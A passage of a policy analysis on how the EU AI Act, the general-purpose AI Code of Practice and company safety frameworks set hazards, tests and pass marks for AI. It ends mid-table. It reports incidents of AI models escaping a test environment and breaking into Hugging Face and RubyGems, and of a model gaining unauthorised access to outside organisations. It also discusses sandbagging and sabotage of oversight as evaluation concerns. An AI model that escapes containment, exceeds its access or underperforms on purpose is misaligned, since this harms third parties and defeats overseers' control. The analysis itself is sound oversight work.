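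According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, an outside assessor called a notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical file, and can have full access to the training and test data when necessary. It can ask for more tests, and must run suitable ones itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters only after every other reasonable way of verifying compliance has failed. A system that passes gets a certificate. If the training data are inadequate, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body also audits the provider periodically after sale.

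An assessor with these powers could have repeated the 787 nail test at a higher temperature. But access does not solve the problem of the missing pass mark. A notified body that receives the hiring company's 80% threshold, say, would have to decide for itself whether 80% was appropriate. Different bodies could reach different answers, and the provider usually chooses which body to apply to. (For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority does the job instead.)

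After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for meeting the requirements, and puts the CE mark on the system. The mark looks much the same whether a notified body or the provider alone did the assessment, except that a notified body adds its identification number. National authorities can investigate the system after it is sold.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes the provider defined in the original file do not count as substantial. Like the FDA's predetermined change control plans, this exemption covers only changes the provider can foresee.

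The Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III without a new law, but it must consider how well self-checks work and whether there are enough notified bodies. The case for extending it is obvious in areas such as law enforcement, where the people at risk did not choose the product and may never learn that its output about them was wrong. But adding assessors would not make the results comparable unless they had definite criteria to apply.

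### What harmonised standards are supposed to add

Harmonised standards are meant to provide that detail. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. National standards bodies comment on the drafts and normally vote on them. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

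A standard gains legal effect when it is cited. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving compliance. This is a considerable advantage for a company that would otherwise have to defend its own choice of method, and it gives the committee's wording great influence over what the law requires in practice.

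The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a revised one of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures that followed. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft could skip the formal vote if national bodies had supported it at the comment stage.

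Such shortcuts are understandable, but they rely more heavily on a few experts whose text may in effect decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported in November that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed.

### Standards for processes, without pass marks

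So far one standard, EN 18286:2026, has legal effect. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, it took effect on October 14, when the Official Journal published the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. European Parliament Research confirms that one harmonised standard came out in October and the rest were still in development.

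iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the contents of an October 2025 draft of EN 18286. The draft covers management responsibility, staff competence, data management, changes to systems, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It also has a chapter on verification and validation, but as part of a company's procedures for developing products of any kind. Because the standard applies equally to AI used in hiring and in power grids, it is very unlikely to specify how accurate either must be. CEN-CENELEC therefore overstated its effect when it wrote, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), that the standard "changes everything".

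The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, matters more for a hazard table because it is meant to support Article 9. National bodies received it for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out a sensible sequence. The provider defines the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk. The provider then adds controls and evaluates the remaining risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole.

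The draft includes examples of hazards in a non-binding "informative" annex. Its testing chapter covers test plans, tests in real-world conditions, monitoring and reports, so it appears to regulate how providers organise their testing without specifying which tests they must run. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft's scope states that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

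If the Commission cites the standard in this form, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity with Article 9 by choosing its own pass mark through a careful process. An authority that thought the mark too low would then have to prove it. For most Annex III systems, the EU procedure sets no fixed pass mark and, unlike the FDA's, requires no outside review before sale.

### The case for thresholds by sector

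Bisconti and Galisai argue that general standards cannot do much better, because tolerance for error depends on the use. A miss rate that is acceptable in online comment moderation could be disastrous in a diagnostic tool. They propose that general standards define the families of tests and the form of the evidence, and that separate documents for each sector set the thresholds. A standard for clinical triage, for example, could require a minimum sensitivity and specificity at a stated prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease), as well as reliable confidence estimates for each demographic group. A rail standard could use the same families of tests with different limits.

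The figures for IDx-DR show why the requirement has to include prevalence. About 24% of the participants in its main analysis had the disease, and about 73% of the people it flagged had it. If a clinic used the device on a population where only 5% had the disease, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 30% of the people flagged would have it. A general standard could require a provider to report these numbers, but people who know the clinic have to decide how many needless referrals are tolerable.

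The argument is convincing for medicine and transport, where regulators and engineers already have methods for setting limits. It is less helpful for asylum or hiring. Deciding how large a gap between men and women to allow in the results of an employer's software is partly a political question, and there may be no established technical body with the authority to answer it. Bisconti and Galisai also recognise that splitting the work creates a risk that problems will be missed because the sector authority and the digital authority each assume the other has dealt with them.

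AI test results are also hard to reproduce, because a model can respond differently to identical input and small changes in the data can sharply reduce its score. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that laboratories vary the conditions in a controlled way and check that the measured property stays within limits. For hazards where nobody knows the right threshold, they propose releasing a system in stages and monitoring it for early signs of harm. That is a reasonable fallback when early failures are small and reversible, but a poor one for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

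The Digital Omnibus is a partial step towards standards by sector. It requires the Commission to request documents that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. These documents could contain thresholds, but the regulation does not require them to, and they would not cover the uses in Annex III.

### The delay until 2027 and 2028

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, partly because the standards are missing. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the systems in Annex III and August 2, 2027 for those in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The other reasons given in the Omnibus are delays in setting up national authorities and the higher costs that companies would face without standards or guidance.

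A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk AI system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to release products early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would improve the product.

The delay also means there is almost no evidence about how well the procedure works for AI. There is no known case yet of it keeping a dangerous system off the market or passing a harmful one.

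### General-purpose models fall outside the procedure

Even when the rules apply in full, they will cover high-risk AI systems and not general-purpose models as such. A company that builds hiring software on a general-purpose model must assess the software. The company will often need information that only the model's developer has, so the Act requires the two to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide.

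A customer may turn a general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk system that its developer never planned. The customer then becomes the provider and takes on the conformity assessment. The original developer must share documents and known failure modes and allow targeted testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough to specify this.

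The assessment of the hiring software would cover how it treats applicants, but not whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. None of the eight areas in Annex III covers that ability. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties under Article 55, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out those duties in more detail. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026, and following the Code does not bring a presumption of conformity.

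## EU rules and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers dangers that an assessment of hiring software would miss. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. It lists four hazards and sets demanding standards for testing, but each company chooses its own tests and decides what result is good enough.

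### What the law requires and where the Code fits

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sums up Article 55 as four duties. The provider must evaluate the model to identify systemic risks, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models released before then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

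The law does not say which evaluations to run. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explains that legislators kept it broad so that it would not go out of date. European standards bodies would normally supply the details, but that can take years. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, instead organised an eleven-month process in which 13 experts led the drafting and more than 1,000 participants contributed. The Commission published the resulting Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk.

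A provider can refuse to sign the Code of Practice and show that it complies in another way, although Soder and Prović expect regulators to scrutinize companies that refuse more closely. The *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a company that followed the Code broke the law. CSET therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it describes it as a "presumption of conformity".

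### One model from risk list to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains a model that is slightly better at biology than its predecessor and much better at operating software by itself. The company needs a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it judges and controls the risks of all its models. It then has to take the new model through a series of steps before selling it in the EU.

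It starts by identifying risks. The Code specifies four that every provider must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier for malicious people to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
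- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company must also look for other systemic risks. It must list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using sources such as incident records and information from the AI Office. The Code's examples range from major accidents to privacy, economic security and the concentration of power. The company then keeps only the risks that meet the legal definition of systemic risk. This filter can remove serious harms. For instance, if older and weaker models can already produce a certain kind of abusive image, the company could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

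For each remaining risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. One might involve a person with some training in biology who uses the model for months to solve laboratory problems. The scenarios determine what is worth testing. A quiz on textbook biology would be weak evidence of whether the model can help when an experiment goes wrong.

Measure 3.2 then requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The company can use question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming (attacks by skilled testers) or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. It must include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. But the Code lists these methods as examples, so the company could leave out the uplift study, which is slow and expensive, if it can defend its other evidence as state of the art.

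The company combines the test results with other information, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and a sum in euros, or a single word (the Code gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples).

Measure 4.1 requires the company to define tiers of model capability for each of the four specified risks and explain how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. The company must also include a safety margin in case the testers missed something, the model improves after the test or someone defeats the safeguards. For other systemic risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

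Under Measure 4.2, the company can go ahead only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then repeat the assessment. The company makes this decision itself. It must state in its Framework whether and how governments or other outsiders can influence the decision, but it may give them no influence.

The company gives the AI Office its reasoning in a Model Report. The report must justify the decision to proceed, state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and give all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as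 it sends an interim report without delay. A model can therefore be on sale before anyone at the AI Office has read the evidence, unlike a new type of medical device, which has to wait for the FDA's decision.

The Code does better on changes to a model. A company must update its report when it has reason to believe that something, such as new tools, further training or an incident, has seriously undermined the report's justification. It must finish the new assessment before releasing a planned change of this kind. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Unlike the FDA's change plans, these rules do not require the company to predict the changes.

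### What Appendix 3 demands of the evidence

Appendix 3 sets quality standards for the tests. An evaluation must have internal validity, meaning its result is accurate in the test setting. Testers might show this with a large enough sample and proof that the model did not see the questions during training. The evaluation must also have external validity, meaning its result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves elsewhere, and other researchers must be able to reproduce it. GS Yuasa's nail test on the 787 battery probably would not have met the external validity requirement, because its conditions did not match those on the aircraft.

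The rules on elicitation are probably the most valuable part. Testers must at least match the skill of the people who would misuse the model in the relevant scenario. If those people could retrain the model to remove its refusals, the testers must try that too. They must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use, and minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. When a company relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable, it must test those safeguards against attack.

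The Code also requires testers to have suitable expertise, and suggests a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. Where appropriate, they must also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which would make it harder for a company to squeeze its safety testing into the last few days before a launch.

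Measure 3.2 calls for evidence about a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) "and/or" effects. The tiers must describe capabilities, but propensities are optional. This is reasonable for biological weapons, where the danger comes mainly from what a model could teach a malicious user. It is a weakness for loss of control, because the danger there depends heavily on whether the model would resist its operators, and a company could define all its tiers without mentioning that.

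Both the company's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must give them adequate time, information and access. Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a company that searches early and cannot find qualified evaluators may go ahead without them, but must take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search.

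The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the particular risk, although the company can disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no materially different risk scenario and no other reason to think the risk has grown. The exception applies to one risk at a time, so the company in the example might claim it for biology, if the improvement is small enough, but is unlikely to qualify for cyber offence.

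It is sensible to spare a company from repeating every test on a smaller version of a model that has already passed. But the Code also lets a company use a reference model that went on sale before the Code was published, provided that the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Such a model may never have had the kind of independent evaluation that Appendix 3 requires. The company could then skip outside testing of the new model because it is similar to one that also lacked proper outside testing.

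### Fixed hazards and open pass marks

The five parts of a hazard table show how far the Code goes.

| Part | What the Code fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| The list | Four risks, and a duty to look for more | Which other risks are systemic |
| The evidence | The quality of the testing | Which tests to run |
| The pass mark | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable |
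| The checker | Independent evaluators, with exceptions, and a report to the AI Office | Which evaluators to use, and whether to release |
| The change rule | A new assessment before a material change | Whether a change is material |

The Code gives figures for security and incident reporting, but not for how much help with a weapon, or how much ability to act without supervision, is too much. Companies must encrypt unreleased models with at least 256-bit security where encryption is appropriate. Their protection against theft must take account of outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. A company must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

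METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template, based mainly on the Code, that shows what a company might write.

| Risk | METR's example of a tier |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The model solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours |
| Chemical and biological weapons | It gives non-experts guidance that significantly raises their chance of causing more than 100 deaths |
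| Loss of control, through automated AI research | It completes, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed |
| Loss of control, through sabotage | It could undermine critical safety work or monitoring inside the company |
| Harmful manipulation | Left blank for the company to fill in |

When a model reaches a tier, the company must add safeguards but need not abandon the model. For the biological tier, METR's list includes identity checks on users who want advanced help, filters, and proof that thousands of hours of attacks have not produced a universal jailbreak, which is one that defeats the safeguards in all cases.

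METR points out that the Code does not prescribe any of these tiers, and that the suggested safeguards may not be enough. A company could set its cyber tier at 40 hours instead of eight. A model that succeeded half the time on 12-hour challenges would then reach METR's tier, which calls for identity checks on users who want its advanced hacking abilities, but not the company's. Both tiers are measurable, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the company had adequately justified the higher one.

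The biological tier is even harder to assess, because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people kill more than 100 others. In its template, METR instead presumes that a model has reached the tier if it performs about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The three companies that developed those models had decided, as a precaution, that the models might have reached a similar level, so METR's threshold depends on their earlier judgements.

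Companies must define their tiers in advance. CSET sees this as some protection against companies adjusting their tolerance just before a release, but the Code still lets a company update its Framework if it explains the change. The AI Office may not see the new version until five business days after the company confirms it. A company with disappointing test results could therefore raise a tier and proceed without the AI Office's permission, though it would leave a record of the change, which has some value.

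### Why the drafters dropped indicators

Earlier versions of the Code came closer to setting measurable requirements. The second draft included what the European Commission called preliminary examples of key performance indicators (KPIs), which measure whether a company is meeting a commitment. These KPIs might not have worked as pass marks for dangerous abilities. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described them as "exemplary", and the drafters were still discussing them.

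The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, removed the key performance indicators and states that none should be expected in the final version. The drafters wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. LexisNexis (2025) describes the change as a move away from prescriptive rules, to give companies flexibility in how they achieve the Code's aims. techUK (2025), a trade association, presents it as part of a reorganisation meant to remove repetition and make the text clearer. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, notes that the drafters kept some indicators by moving them into the measures.

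As with pass marks in legislation, the best reason to leave out numbers is that AI tests become outdated quickly. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, cites METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, agents would go from eight-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks in 21 months, and a test made up of eight-hour tasks would no longer separate good models from each other. Vanschoren also considers tests for manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage. A fixed score on a poor test could do harm, because companies would train for it and then cite the result as proof of compliance.

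However, this is a better argument against fixing the test than against fixing the level of danger. A model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon is no less of a threat to the public when every competing model can do the same. The Code could have described a minimum tier for each specified risk and let companies measure it with the best available test. METR wrote something like this for three of the four risks.

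The case against the drafters' choice is also about incentives. CSET cites assessments which found that almost no frontier developer had defined an acceptable level of risk. The Code now requires companies to define one, but the standard for that level depends largely on words such as "appropriate". Under the glossary, an appropriate measure can be one that follows best practice, which it defines as what is "accepted amongst providers" of these models as working best. If all the leading companies chose lax tiers, each could cite the others' tiers as best practice. The Code's requirement for state-of-the-art testing limits how far they can lower the quality of the evidence, but not how much risk they can accept.

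The drafters were probably right not to fix scores for manipulation and loss of control in 2025. The decision is harder to defend for cyber offence, where Vanschoren describes the benchmarks as quite mature. The reporting rules may eventually help make up for the lack of fixed scores, since they will let the AI Office compare companies' tiers and see which are unusually permissive. The Code requires companies to read it in line with any guidance from the Office, so the Office could recommend minimum tiers without reopening the whole text.

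### A proposal to combine two kinds of benchmark

Vanschoren's study addresses the preliminary question of how to decide whether a model has systemic risk. He wrote it for a collection of expert reports from the Joint Research Centre, and the collection's editors stress that it does not represent the Commission's position.

He argues that a model's general ability doesn't fully indicate how dangerous it is. A very capable model may be fairly safe, while a less capable one may still be useful for a cyberattack. He therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do in general, with safety benchmarks, which measure how readily it produces particular harms.

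To keep costs down, the testing would have two stages. Every general-purpose model would get cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps using simulated conversations. Models that score above a threshold, or that a company intends for a sensitive area such as medicine or critical infrastructure, would then get detailed tests for specific risks such as biological weapons. A group of experts would set the threshold, and Vanschoren suggests reviewing the benchmarks about every six months.

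The first stage does not quite fit his own argument. A mediocre model with unusually good knowledge of pathogens would score below the capability threshold, and the quick checks would not cover biology. Unless its developer intended it for a sensitive area, nobody would give it the detailed test that could reveal the problem. Adding short biology and cyber checks to the first stage would easily improve it. The law is a bigger obstacle, because it ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A weaker model with one dangerous skill may not qualify as a systemic risk, however badly it does on a safety benchmark.

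There is a good case for replacing the computation threshold with a measure more closely tied to actual danger. The Code's drafters wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and in July 2025 they urged the Commission to explore thresholds based partly on capability. Soder and Prović estimated at the time that around 33 models already exceeded 10^25 operations. The two figures are closer than they look because one provider can have several models. Vanschoren's scheme could remove some of those models from the category and add others, but he does not propose a score for either trigger.

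### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

OpenAI and Mistral signed the Code of Practice within a week of its publication, according to Soder and Prović. CSET reported that Google and Anthropic had also expressed support, while Meta said it would not sign. Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from Article 55. The "more than 180 organizations" in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a different code, on transparency and the labelling of AI-generated content.

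The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models for their first year, but it has had that power since August 2, 2026. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), it can demand information, test a model or have others test it, and order a company to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also fine a company for a misleading answer. Before ordering changes, the Commission will usually hold talks in which the company can offer its own commitments.

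The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the Office's safety unit. The shortage matters more under this Code than under one with fixed pass marks, because staff have to judge whether each company's justification is convincing.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 recipients, mostly companies that were not yet in informal contact with the Office. The Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access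 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

The Commission has focused much of its attention on incidents. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the company had to report it but that similar future incidents may not be reportable.

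In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal report, and adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. The Code's five-day deadline applies only to a "serious" breach, and the Code doesn't give a measure of seriousness.

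In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and had then asked them about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the report, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

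Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Code is clearer than the law, as it asks companies to assess risks throughout development and to isolate unreleased models so that they cannot copy themselves out. But the full assessment and the Model Report are not due until a model goes on the market. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability, at a stage when a company may not yet have sent the AI Office any results.

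## Company safety frameworks: capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them

Signing the Code of Practice commits a company to defining tiers of dangerous ability, and several leading developers had already written such tiers into their own safety frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023, a company first tried it that September, and twelve developers later published such policies. The policies state fairly clearly which safeguards go with which dangerous abilities, but they are much vaguer about the evidence required. The company that writes a threshold also decides whether its models have reached it. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met one of its own thresholds, three months after telling the public that it had not.

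### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

In a safety framework, a company first identifies a way a model could cause severe harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its ordinary precautions would no longer be enough. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

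The company tests each new model for the ability and releases it with ordinary precautions if the model falls well short of the threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards. For the biological threshold, Anthropic filters questions and answers, makes exemptions for trusted users, has its own testers attack the system, rewards outsiders who find jailbreaks, and uses security controls to prevent theft.

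Test results are often ambiguous, so a company may also apply the safeguards when it cannot show that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" critical hacking ability in its unreleased Astra model. Under this rule, a weak or inconclusive test leads to more caution, whereas GS Yuasa's weak test of the 787 battery led to less. But the company still decides how much evidence is enough to rule out a capability.

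### The three frameworks side by side

As of December 2, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 8, as the newest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached version 2 in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

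| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| One threshold | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings |
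| Evidence | Tests of ability and behaviour, plus anything else relevant, in a report every three to six months | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Tests throughout the model's life |
| Safeguards | Filters, access controls and security for weapons; monitoring and research projects for automated research | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | Plans to reduce the risk, and stronger security against theft |
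| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Google, internally |
| What the company can change alone | Everything, with its board's approval and a public record | Everything, including weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Everything; it has published four versions since May 2024 |

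Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's is met when AI doubles the pace of research, while OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI also has a lower "High" level, which compares the model to a capable research assistant for every researcher. A regulator who asked each company whether it had crossed its own threshold could get different answers about equally powerful models.

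The lists of hazards differ too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Measurability is a reasonable condition for a list of tests, but it excludes hazards that nobody yet knows how to test. OpenAI dropped persuasion in the same revision, saying it did not fit the criteria. An earlier version had covered a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calls OpenAI's argument for the change "entirely unpersuasive".

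Five months later Google did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports. OpenAI still has to assess manipulation in Europe because it signed the Code of Practice. OpenAI has written a separate document on how its practices fit such legal requirements.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, despite the alarm over its Mythos model. Until October 2024, it had one for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, the hazard Sam Altman described to the Senate. Anthropic then changed that threshold to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had specified required stronger safeguards.

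### Strong arguments without fixed tests

The first version of Anthropic's policy relied on tests that the company specified in advance. Anthropic dropped this approach in 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It now says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is under control. This resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

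The approach lets a company use the best evidence available, but "strong" does not specify how much evidence is enough. Critics find the same gap in other companies' frameworks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, argues that the sections on safeguards do not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, welcomes the tougher security standard, which now includes measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, but finds the new governance section thin and the framework too dependent on internal judgement.

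Anthropic also separates what it thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do regardless of its competitors. For automated research, it recommends security that would probably defeat even well-resourced attackers, and controls that would stop the company's chief executive from misusing a model. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish its findings. It does not promise to reach the recommended level before it continues.

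### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic treats automated AI research as a hazard because it could make every other dangerous ability arrive very quickly. The company would reach the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI caused a "dramatic acceleration" in progress.

For the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve overall. A doubling means as much progress in one year as in two years at the old pace. For example, if bigger computers and better methods together normally improve models by a factor of 9 each year, double the pace would be a factor of 81 (9 × 9), not 18. The old pace is the fastest Anthropic had sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible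 that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling and that progress will speed up further.

Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays level. The company said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize".

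Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to make this kind of estimate accurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended larger and more detailed surveys alongside other evidence.

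The next report came out in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic again considered the threshold unmet, but was "less confident". In the public version, Anthropic described AI's effect on research as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

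In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

On the same day, METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence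 interval 1.5 to 2.8).

As with the retinal screening device, the verdict depends on the rule.

| Rule for declaring a doubling | Figure to compare with 2 | Threshold met? |
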